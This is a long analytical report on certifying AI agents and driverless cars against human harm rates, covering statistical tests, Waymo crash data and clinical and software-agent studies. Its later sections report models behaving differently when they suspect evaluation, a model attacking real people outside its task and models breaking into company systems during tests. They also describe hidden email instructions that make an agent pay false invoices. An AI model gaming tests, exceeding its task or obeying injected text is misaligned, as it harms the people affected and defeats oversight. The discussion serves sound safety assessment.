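*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version of the software the claim covers. Under that rule, an agent that does 10,000 tasks a month and is updated monthly would never complete, on any one version, the 30,000 tasks needed for even the smallest certification test.

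Bayesian methods can give some weight to evidence gathered before a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor is initially 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little, because the assessor's initial confidence limits the result. The calculation covers only new conditions, and the paper leaves software updates to later work.

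*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use old logs to assess an AI agent after it has been changed. The method replays each logged task up to the point where the new system would first act differently. If the new system would never act differently, the logged outcome still applies. If a new safety gate would stop the task at that point, the outcome depends on the harm already done and on the value the operator assigns to stopping. If the agent would continue in a different way, the operator needs similar logged cases, new runs from a saved state at that point, or worst-case bounds.

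They tested this on a coding agent with two proposed gates that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. Harm meant breaking a rule of the test environment, and a gate could be approved only if at most 25% of tasks caused harm:

| | Harm, from 7,200 logged tasks alone | Harm, with reruns | Harm in live use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | refuse |
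| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | approve |

The logs alone did not provide enough evidence for either decision. Rerunning the agent provided enough for both, using about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to do the same.

Replacing the model is a much bigger change than adding a gate. When Zhao and colleagues tried a new model on 99 logged tasks, it reproduced none of them, so they couldn't use the old log to determine how the new model would do on those tasks. Replaying the log also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't react to the change in advance. Telling the agent about a gate made it abandon more tasks than the replay predicted.

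For rare harms, even a small change makes the old record inconclusive. If an update alters the course of 1% of tasks, the old record can't rule out catastrophes in up to 1,000 tasks per 100,000, whereas people cause ten. But reruns can focus on that 1%. If the old record has established that the other tasks cause no catastrophes, the regulator need only show that fewer than one in 100 of the altered tasks do, which takes 299 reruns without a catastrophe instead of 30,000 new tasks. The reruns must reproduce real conditions, and the regulator must be able to trust the claim about the other 99%.

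The alarm can also be slow to detect a dangerous update, because a long good record beforehand can leave the fund well below £1. Giving every monthly version a fresh £1 avoids this delay but raises the chance of a false alarm to as much as 46% a year. The regulator can instead divide a single £1 into twelve parts, start betting with one part at each monthly update, and sound the alarm when the total reaches £20. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% a year, but a dangerous version takes about 83% longer to detect than with a fresh £1.

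An agent can change without an update. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists three things to monitor: the agent's memory and retrieved documents, its tool versions, and its workload. A new tool version should count as an update if it could affect severe harms.

### A procedure for regulators

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose releasing a car once evidence supports the expectation that it will meet its safety target, then using operational data to increase confidence. They consider a robust safety culture essential. A regulator should also limit exposure, because the expectation can be wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of a release to a conservative forecast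 of failure-free operation.

A regulator can set the size of each stage according to how much harm it is prepared to risk. Suppose it believes that a new agent has at most ten times the human catastrophe rate, and it will accept nine extra catastrophes in the worst case. The first stage can then have 10,000 tasks. If none causes a catastrophe, the agent's rate is below 30 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, so the second stage can have 45,000 tasks with the same worst-case number of extra catastrophes. One catastrophe in the first stage would reduce the second to about 24,000 tasks.

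For every task, including harmless ones, operators should report the version used, the conditions and the outcome. Salako and Muhammad show that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to be cautious. Logs should also show when harm occurred. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, logs with this timing were enough to certify that a gate kept harm to at most 6.4% of tasks. Without the timing, the certified limit was 15.9%, because analysts could not tell whether the gate would have acted before or after the harm.

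Late reports make an agent look safer than it is, since a task counts as harmless until someone reports harm. The tester should settle each round only after a fixed waiting period, which should be the same for people and agents, and fix the stakes before any reports on that round arrive. The agent keeps working during this period. If agent C does 1,000 tasks a day and the period is 90 days, it will cause about 13 or 14 catastrophes before the first round is settled, compared with nine for people. The exposure limit should therefore cap the number of tasks still awaiting an outcome. Early signals such as complaints can justify a closer look in the meantime, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that harmless changes in the data should not trigger costly intervention.

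The rule should also say in advance what each alarm requires:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A harm larger than any the baseline covers | The operator reports it within a day and suspends that kind of task during the investigation |
| The fund reaches £5 | The operator stops expanding and gives the regulator its full logs |
| The fund reaches £20, mainly because of minor harms | A named official decides whether the agent may continue and publishes the reasons |
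| The fund reaches £20, mainly because of severe harms | The operator returns to the last approved version or to people |

The first row is necessary because even the worst disaster could not set off the alarm alone. No single round can more than double the fund, so starting from £1, it takes at least five bad rounds to set it off. The £5 warning has up to a 20% chance of being false, which is acceptable for pausing expansion but too high for a withdrawal.

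Separate funds for each level help show which level caused an alarm. Arnold and colleagues used their test to ask whether baseball batters do better the third time they face the pitcher Blake Snell in a game. By the end of the 2020 season, the combined fund was at 17.4, the separate fund for home runs was at about 31.6, and the funds for the other levels showed little evidence. A regulator should use the separate funds only for diagnosis, because picking the largest of several funds after seeing the results raises the false-alarm rate.

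Returning to an earlier version may bring back security flaws that the update fixed, and people can take over the work only if the operator has kept enough staff. Stopping every copy at once can also cause harm, as with the stalled robotaxis in Wuhan, so operators should rehearse a gradual withdrawal. For software agents, a milder response may be enough. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) runs a similar betting alarm inside individual tasks, where it can stop the agent, pass the task to a person or make the agent look up its information again before it gives a risky answer.

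### Why silence is not a certificate

A year without an alarm may mean only that there was too little evidence. If agent C does 10,000 tasks a month, the alarm will take about five years to sound. By then, C will have caused about 90 catastrophes, while people would have caused 60. The fund also stays low if operators fail to report harms or if the tester has staked too little on the levels where the agent is dangerous.

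To establish dominance, the tester must run the separate certification bets described earlier alongside the alarm. The agent should stay at its current stage until either the alarm fund or the smallest certification fund reaches £20.

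## Applying the test to driverless cars

Waymo's robotaxis are the best case for trying the procedure, because the company publishes its mileage and federal rules require it to report its crashes. The cars have now driven far enough for a regulator to compare most of their exceedance curve with that of local human drivers. The main gaps in the comparison are deaths, freeway driving and every other operator's cars.

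### The Insurance Institute's study

The most independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full study behind the IIHS figure of 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS paid for the study, but the crash reports came from the operators and the mileage came from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more lacked a usable description, which left 736.

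Most of the 736 incidents were too minor to compare with human crashes. Operators had to report any physical contact, whereas people usually tell the police only about injuries or substantial damage, and often don't report even those. The researchers therefore read every description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79, and kept both groups to avoid making the cars look safer than they were. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

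Those 64 crashes happened over 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas crashed at a rate of 4.06 per million miles over 222 billion miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Both figures exclude freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a person at the wheel.

The 68% depends heavily on which incidents the researchers filtered out. If they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in their sample, the rate would have been 7.4 per million, 83% higher than the human rate. If they had counted only the definite cases, it would have been 88% lower than the human rate. Operators noted some police involvement in 16% of the incidents that the researchers had judged too minor to report. Adding back 16% of Waymo's 308 excluded incidents would raise its rate to about 2.26 per million, still 44% below the human rate. So it is fairly clear that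 Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate at this lowest level of harm, but not how much lower.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers compare its cars with police-reported human crashes, reweighted to match where the cars drive in each city. In a study covering 56.7 million miles, they found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, though Waymo cautioned that this result rested on few events. Waymo's newest figures, announced in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles to the end of June. They show 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had three crashes in that last category, where human drivers would have had about 58.

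Waymo supplied the mileage, the crash reports and the analysis, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Its count of serious crashes depends on police reports that it has to request, and it marks a crash as unknown if no report arrives in time. More than 40 of the unknown crashes would have to be serious before the difference from human drivers stopped being statistically significant.

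The human crash data are also incomplete, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes that deploy an airbag, so it probably understates them.

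The choice of area affects the human baseline more than the adjustment for under-reporting does. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.28. The under-reporting adjustment accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars work. Waymo's figure is the better match for its own driving. But even against the lower IIHS baseline, Waymo's cars had 48% fewer injury crashes per mile in San Francisco, at 0.67 per million miles. The same comparison gives reductions of 51% in Los Angeles, 59% in Phoenix and 64% in Austin.

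### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re led two studies of these claims with Waymo. Four of the six people who wrote the larger study also worked on Waymo's crash comparisons, so this evidence is not independent of the company.

The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that in the second study, which covered 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. The rates of these claims were 88% and 92% lower, respectively, than for human drivers in the same regions.

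The second study also used a stricter baseline, people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions barely changed, at 86% and 90%. This comparison helps address the "risk subsidy" problem, in which an automated driver gets credit for safety that comes from a new car's equipment, such as its brakes. The newer human-driven cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the general fleet, so modern equipment can explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

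Claims against the car's insurer mostly concern crashes that somebody blames on the car, so they provide little evidence about crashes that another driver started but a better driver in the car's place would have avoided. Two injury claims are also far too few to show how severe the injuries tend to be.

### Empty cars, tow trucks and company narratives

A robotaxi crash puts fewer people at risk of injury when the robotaxi is empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS data, 31 were empty. Crashes caused only property damage 81% of the time when the Waymo car was empty and 55% of the time when it was occupied.

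Jang measured this effect in the single-author study of crash types mentioned earlier, which used public federal files. It covers 2,450 incidents from all operators, including 828 from 2021 to 2024, the years with matching human data. Among the more severe crashes, 66% of crashes of human-driven cars injured somebody, compared with 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with a passenger. Leaving out the empty cars therefore shrinks the gap by about 42%, from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8.

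Jang's 42% figure applies to how often a crash injures somebody, not to the whole safety advantage, which also depends on how often cars crash. The effect on injuries per mile is therefore smaller. If every crash of unknown severity in the IIHS study, human or Waymo, injured somebody, Waymo's injury rate would be 75% below the human rate. If empty Waymo cars had also caused injuries as often as occupied ones, it would be 66% below. Waymo adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes.

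The comparison depends on whether miles driven without a passenger count as exposure. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, the IIHS rate of 1.28 per million miles becomes 2.56 per million miles with a passenger. That is still 37% below the human rate overall, but in San Francisco it would be 30% above. Taxis with human drivers also travel empty, so a fair comparison per trip would need their records, and no public source has them in enough detail.

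Tows are misleading for a different reason. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow and 159 in which only the other vehicle did. Usually the driverless car is standing still and the other vehicle hits it, so if tows depended only on damage, the other vehicle should need one more often. But operators collect a driverless car that cannot resume driving itself, even if only a sensor is damaged. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a severe crash, reversing crashes looked ten times as common among driverless cars as among human-driven ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left in the sample. A harm scale for driverless cars should therefore not use tows of the driverless car itself.

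The operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model classify them and checked the results against the recorded points of contact. The contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because its output reflected the operators' wording. Jang therefore used the contact data to study rear-end crashes. In the more severe ones, driverless cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as another vehicle struck them, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers. Abrupt braking could produce the same pattern by causing the cars to be hit more often. The IIHS data count against that explanation for Waymo, whose cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers, though the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

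### The verdict at each level of severity

The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that average local drivers would have had over the same distance. The rows for 50 million miles use the IIHS data, and the rest use Waymo's. The counts in Waymo's rows are calculated from its published rates and percentages. The intervals in those rows are calculated as if crashes were independent and the human rate were known exactly.

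| Crashes at least this severe | Miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio | 95% interval | Supports certification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 | yes |
| Any injury | 50 million | 14 | 75 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 | yes |
| Any injury | 271 million | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 | yes |
| Airbag deployed | 271 million | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 | yes |
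| Serious injury or death | 271 million | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 | yes |
| Death | 271 million | 0 to 3 | about 6 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | undecided |

On surface streets, Waymo therefore has restricted first-order dominance over average local drivers, from police-reportable crashes up to the combined category of serious injury or death. Nothing in the table contradicts dominance at any severity level.

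Deaths need a separate calculation, because Waymo does not report them separately. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes, or 0.022 per million miles, which gives about six over Waymo's distance. This rate is about twice the national death rate used in the 275-million-mile calculation, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. Any fatal Waymo crashes are among its three most serious. The fleet would pass a certification test for deaths at the 5% level if no more than one of those three was fatal, but would not pass if two or three were. The human figure is approximate for Waymo's mix of streets, and the IIHS study did not include Atlanta, so a regulator should ask Waymo for its number of fatal crashes and build a proper baseline before deciding.

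Second-order dominance is undecided for the same reason. On the earlier scale, an injury counts as 10 and a death as 100. Assume that no crash killed more than one person. Even if all three serious crashes were fatal, Waymo's injury crashes would add up to about 2,100 units of harm, against 10,800 for human drivers, so Waymo's average harm is clearly lower. But only deaths exceed a threshold of 10 on this scale, so the expected excess above that threshold is as uncertain as the death rate. Crashes that kill several people are rarer still, and no fleet has driven far enough to compare them.

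All of these results compare Waymo with average drivers, because Waymo's ideal attentive driver has no crash rate per mile. If a safety factor of 2 is used instead, every row that supports certification still does, because each of those intervals ends below 0.5. If careful drivers have about half the average crash rate at each of these levels, Waymo is safer than they are too. But Waymo would fail the tenfold reduction that Families for Safe Streets demands, because the interval for injury crashes rules out a reduction greater than about sevenfold.

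### Results by city and by group

The first column below uses IIHS data to the end of 2024, and the other two use Waymo's data to June 2026:

| | Police-reportable crashes | Any injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower, shown | 71% lower, shown | 1 against 9.5, shown |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower, shown | 65% lower, shown | 0 against 10, shown |
| San Francisco | 35% lower, shown | 90% lower, shown | 2 against 33, shown |
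| Austin | 4% higher, undecided | 84% lower, shown | 0 against 3.6, narrowly shown |
| Atlanta | no data | 87% lower, shown | 0 against 1.9, undecided |

Austin's 4% increase comes from two crashes in about 555,000 miles, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers. The true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. San Francisco's 35% reduction is more certain, but its interval still runs from 4% to 58%, and Waymo would fail the test there at this level with a safety factor of 2. The wide IIHS baseline probably makes Waymo look worse in San Francisco than it is.

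Human drivers covering Waymo's distance in Austin would have had about a 3% chance of no serious crash, which is just low enough to pass a 5% test. In Atlanta the chance is about 15%, too high to pass. A rule that forbids a higher crash rate in any one operating domain would therefore need more miles from Atlanta, and newer figures on minor crashes from Austin, before it could certify the whole service. Pooling data across cities would speed this up if the cities were alike. In his pricing paper, Jang estimated how much weight an insurer setting a city's rate should give that city's own record rather than the combined record of all cities. With 648 crashes over 116 million miles, the weight was only 12% to 46%. That is reasonable for setting a premium, but a regulator who relied as heavily on the average could miss a city where the cars do badly.

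People outside the car also appear to be safer. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. They had nine with cyclists, compared with 65 for human drivers, and eight with motorcyclists, compared with 43. The earlier IIHS data showed a cyclist crash rate 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher.

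### Freeways, recalls and recent crashes

None of these comparisons covers freeways, where Waymo has recently had trouble. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The problem recurred, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways from 11 November after three of them entered a closed section of Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

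Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 20 November it announced two more recalls (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026). They cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, and the second concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers, 2026).

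Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, so it adds nothing to the exceedance curve. The incident still matters because a car that drives into a closed lane at freeway speed could kill several road workers, and every car with the same software could make the same mistake. Such harm is too rare for the crash record to measure. California's response fits this kind of evidence because it withdrew permission only for the roads where nobody has shown dominance. Assessing a fault shared by the whole fleet also requires the separate comparison by fleet and day, because the per-mile record doesn't measure that risk.

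The most serious recent crash happened on a city street in Phoenix on 16 November. It involved two Waymo cars and left one person with life-threatening injuries and two others less badly hurt (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). It happened too late to be included in the published figures. Waymo counts each crashed vehicle separately, so this crash could raise Phoenix's total of serious crashes from one to three. With 9.5 expected by June, the probability of three or fewer is about 1.5%, so Waymo would still pass the test, but two more crashes like this one would make it fail.

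The published record also combines every version of the software since 2020. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, which is encouraging but could be due to chance. Waymo is now moving its system to a new Hyundai model. A certificate for the old fleet should cover the new one only once the operator has shown that the old evidence applies to it.

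### Why the result stops at Waymo

No other American operator in the IIHS study publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 41 police-reportable crashes while operating without a driver, 32 of them in San Francisco. Its crash rate in the city would equal the human rate if it had driven about 13 million miles there, and would be twice the human rate if it had driven half that distance.

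There is also little reason to assume that other companies' cars resemble Waymo's. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's. Industry-wide figures obscure such differences because most of the crashes are Waymo's, including 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison. If an analyst selects only reports that list no operator of any kind, Waymo accounts for all but one of the crashes, because Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator.

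Teoh and colleagues recommend that operators report mileage every month, broken down by place and by whether a person was supervising. They also want operators to clearly mark one main record for each crash and to use the same injury scale as the police. These changes would take operators little effort, since they already know how far their cars drive.

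## Applying the test to software and medical agents

Regulators can test Waymo's record because the company logs its cars' mileage and police record the severity of injuries that human drivers cause. An agent that edits files, answers customers or advises on treatment has no equivalent of mileage, and few employers record their staff's mistakes by severity. The harms also differ in kind, and many come from failing to act.

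### Counting exposure without mileage

Software agents leave logs, so a developer can count runs. Anthropic did this after its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access and found three incidents. It later found a fourth among transcripts that the search had missed, so it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe.

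Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about two per 100,000, while four in 481 million is about one per 120 million. The second rate is over 2,500 times lower, largely because only 2% of the transcripts in the wider search showed signs of internet access. A developer can therefore make almost any agent look safe by counting runs in which it had no chance to do the harm. The regulator should specify the type of task as well as the unit before anyone counts incidents.

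### Severity in clinical advice

Medicine offers the closest comparison of people and language models by severity of harm. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists, and changed details to protect the patients. They listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might recommend in response, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 mean that leaving the action out could cause mild, moderate and severe harm, respectively. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 mean that taking the action could cause those same levels of harm, and scores of 4 to 6 mean that the action is equivocal. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agree.

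In the first version of the study, 31 models advised on the cases. The best made about 12 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst about 40. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up half of all harmful errors and 77% of severe ones. A harm scale that counted only an agent's actions would miss most of the severe errors and would favour an agent that declined every difficult question.

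Wu and colleagues also scored a reference program that gave every patient only reassurance. It made 29 severe errors, fewer than the worst models. But 29% of its cases contained a severe error, versus at most 22% for any model, so the worst models must have made more than one severe error in some cases. Whether those models are safer than doing nothing depends on whether the harm scale adds up the errors in a case or counts only the worst one.

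Ten physicians answered 30 of the cases without AI. The best model scored 9.7 points higher than the physicians on a safety score that combines mild, moderate and severe errors, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The 2026 version of the study adds a randomised trial in which 101 generalists each answered two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Its main measure is a single score that rewards answers for including the right actions and leaving out the wrong ones, with mild, moderate and severe harms weighted 1, 8 and 24.

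These published results compare averages, which can hide an increase in severe errors. If physicians make 30 moderate and 10 severe errors in 100 cases, their weighted total is 480. A model that makes 9 moderate and 15 severe errors has a total of 432, so it looks safer despite making more severe errors. Wu and colleagues also chose the weights to keep the ranking of models stable, so the weights don't measure how much worse one harm is than another.

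An analyst who had the graded answers could run a dominance test by counting how many contain at least a mild, a moderate or a severe error, and comparing physicians with a model at each level without using the weights. The models answered 1,100 versions of the 100 cases, but results for versions of the same case are so strongly correlated that they provide only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. The physicians gave 202 answers without AI. If they made a severe error in 20% of cases and a model did so in 10%, the model would have roughly a 70% to 80% chance of passing at the severe level, assuming that the physicians' answers are correlated to the same degree. The test would measure only potential harm, since nobody followed the advice, and it would not separate deaths from other severe harms.

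The choice of physicians matters as much as the sample size. Primary-care doctors sent these questions to specialists, so specialists are the natural baseline, and beating generalists is an easier test. Wu and colleagues point out that access to specialists is limited and that inaction also harms patients. A generalist's own plan is a fair baseline when the patient would otherwise get no specialist advice, but this comparison should be stated in the rule. Weak baselines are common in AI research. For a 2025 position paper, Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used in model evaluations and found the methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons.

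The trial also provides the assisted baseline that most studies lack. Physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than without it, although they left out many of its good suggestions. If they had adopted everything it suggested, they would have outscored both their own answers and the model's.

Averaging can also hide severe harm within a single case. *IatroBench* (2026) grades harmful omissions by six models from 0 to 4 in 60 clinical scenarios, and for 18 of these it gives each model's mean grade over five answers. A mean of 0.8 could come from four answers graded 1 and one graded 0, or from four harmless answers graded 0 and one graded 4, the worst grade, so a dominance test needs the five separate grades.

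### Severity scores for software agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. A language model checked each run for broken rules, such as exposing personal data or deleting something without permission. A run with violations gets the weight of its worst one, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is

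1 − P(violation) × average weight of the runs with a violation.

Rabanser and colleagues keep this safety score out of their overall reliability figure, because averaging it with other qualities could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. That is a good reason, but the safety score is also an average, so an agent with low-severity violations in 8% of runs gets the same 0.98 as one with high-severity violations in 2%. They credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, though Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing risk to a product of this kind.

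The severity grades are more useful than the score, because the shares of runs with a violation of at least low, medium and high severity form an exceedance curve with three points. But the study compares models only with one another. To compare them with people, researchers would have to give office workers the same tasks, tools and rules, and grade their work the same way.

### Calibrated limits on harm

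Another approach blocks risky actions before the agent takes them. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model, the Guardian, to an agent that operates a phone. The Guardian scores the risk of each proposed tap or swipe from 0 to 1. Actions scoring at or below a threshold τ go ahead. The rest go to a third model, which can stop the agent, ask the user to confirm or tell the agent to reconsider.

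The user chooses a harm limit α. The developer takes n actions with known labels, harmful or harmless, and sets τ to the largest value for which

(1 + number of harmful actions scoring τ or less) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 labelled actions and α at 1%, at most nine harmful actions may fall below the threshold. The added 1 allows for the next action being harmful. If new actions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the expected rate of harmful actions that go ahead is at most α.

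Feng and colleagues interpret this as a guarantee that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. However, the formula divides by all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If the Guardian blocks half of them, up to 2% of those that go ahead could be harmful. The limit is also per action, so a task with 50 independent actions, each with a 1% chance of harm, has about a 40% chance of including a harmful one.

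CORA doesn't compare the agent with people, because the user can pick any α, and its yes-or-no label treats a misdirected photo and an emptied bank account as equal. A developer could fix both problems by having the Guardian judge whole tasks, replacing the label with the excess harm over a threshold t, and setting α to the expected excess for humans. The largest possible excess would replace the added 1. The developer would repeat the calculation at every t and use the lowest τ. In the running example, this would take at least 9,999 labelled tasks for t = 100. The result would hold on average, not with 95% confidence, so it could not replace a certification test. It would also ignore harm from blocking tasks that people needed done.

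### Agents that suspect a test

A certification test is useful only if the agent behaves in the test as it will at work. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that in 96% of episodes in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

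Suppose that an agent causes no catastrophes when it suspects a test, and 30 per 100,000 tasks when it does not, three times the human rate. If it suspects a test in 96% of test tasks but never in real use, its rate during testing is 1.2 per 100,000. The smallest certification test requires 30,000 tasks without a catastrophe, and the agent has a 70% chance of passing it. The agent would almost certainly pass a test of 200,000 tasks, which allows 12 catastrophes. Keeping only the tasks in which the agent showed no suspicion would leave 1,200 of the 30,000, far too few to certify it.

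A model's suspicion that it is being evaluated doesn't always change its behaviour, and the change can go either way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured had an effect, which reversed when the stated purpose was wrong.

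peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a quick experiment with a less reassuring result. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. If severe harms fell by the same proportion as cheating did, a test would understate the real rate almost fivefold, and the agent would need to pass with a safety factor of 5.

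Developers seldom publish estimates of how an agent's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts but offered little estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Regulators should require developers to run a sample of tasks with and without cues that suggest a test, and base the final decision on real work wherever possible.

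Every harm in a test should also count, even if the agent believed that nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which the model tried to attack real people outside its task. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked, that attacking would harm real people.

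### Attackers who search for failures

Attackers cause a different problem because they choose the agent's inputs. If a hidden instruction that makes an agent pay a false invoice appears in one in ten million ordinary emails, a test of 30,000 tasks will almost certainly miss it. But a criminal who discovers it can send it a thousand times in a morning, so the agent's past harm rate does not limit its future rate.

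That rate depends on how hard somebody searches. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some bypass, but the time its testers needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their study. CORA fixes the user's goal at the start and treats text on the screen as evidence instead of instructions, which should make some attacks harder, but its statistical guarantee fails if attackers change the distribution of actions.

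People fall for fraud too, so a fair test would give the same attackers equal time and money to deceive the staff and the agent. The regulator could then compare how much harm the attackers cause in each case at each budget. A pass would apply only to the budgets and methods tested. A trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably also work on the others.

### A trial for refund requests

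Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The error rates below are assumptions, which the shop would replace with results from an audit of past work.

The baseline group is the shop's trained staff, working at their normal speed and with their normal software. The shop randomly assigns incoming requests to staff or to the agent. It doesn't tell the staff or the agent which requests belong to the trial, since people may also take more care when they know someone is checking. The unit of exposure is one customer's request, from the first message until 60 days after the decision.

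Harm is the amount of money that ends up with the wrong party. Refusing a valid £50 refund counts the same as paying an invalid one, so there is no advantage in refusing difficult requests. Auditors work out the correct refund without knowing who handled the request. Complaints alone would miss most overpayments, because customers rarely complain about receiving too much. The payment system blocks refunds above £2,000, and the shop tests that limit separately.

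If the agent makes errors half as often as staff at every threshold, it needs these sample sizes for about an 80% chance of passing a 5% certification test:

| Loss of at least | Staff errors per 10,000 requests | Agent errors per 10,000 requests | Requests in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 200 | 100 | 2,000 |
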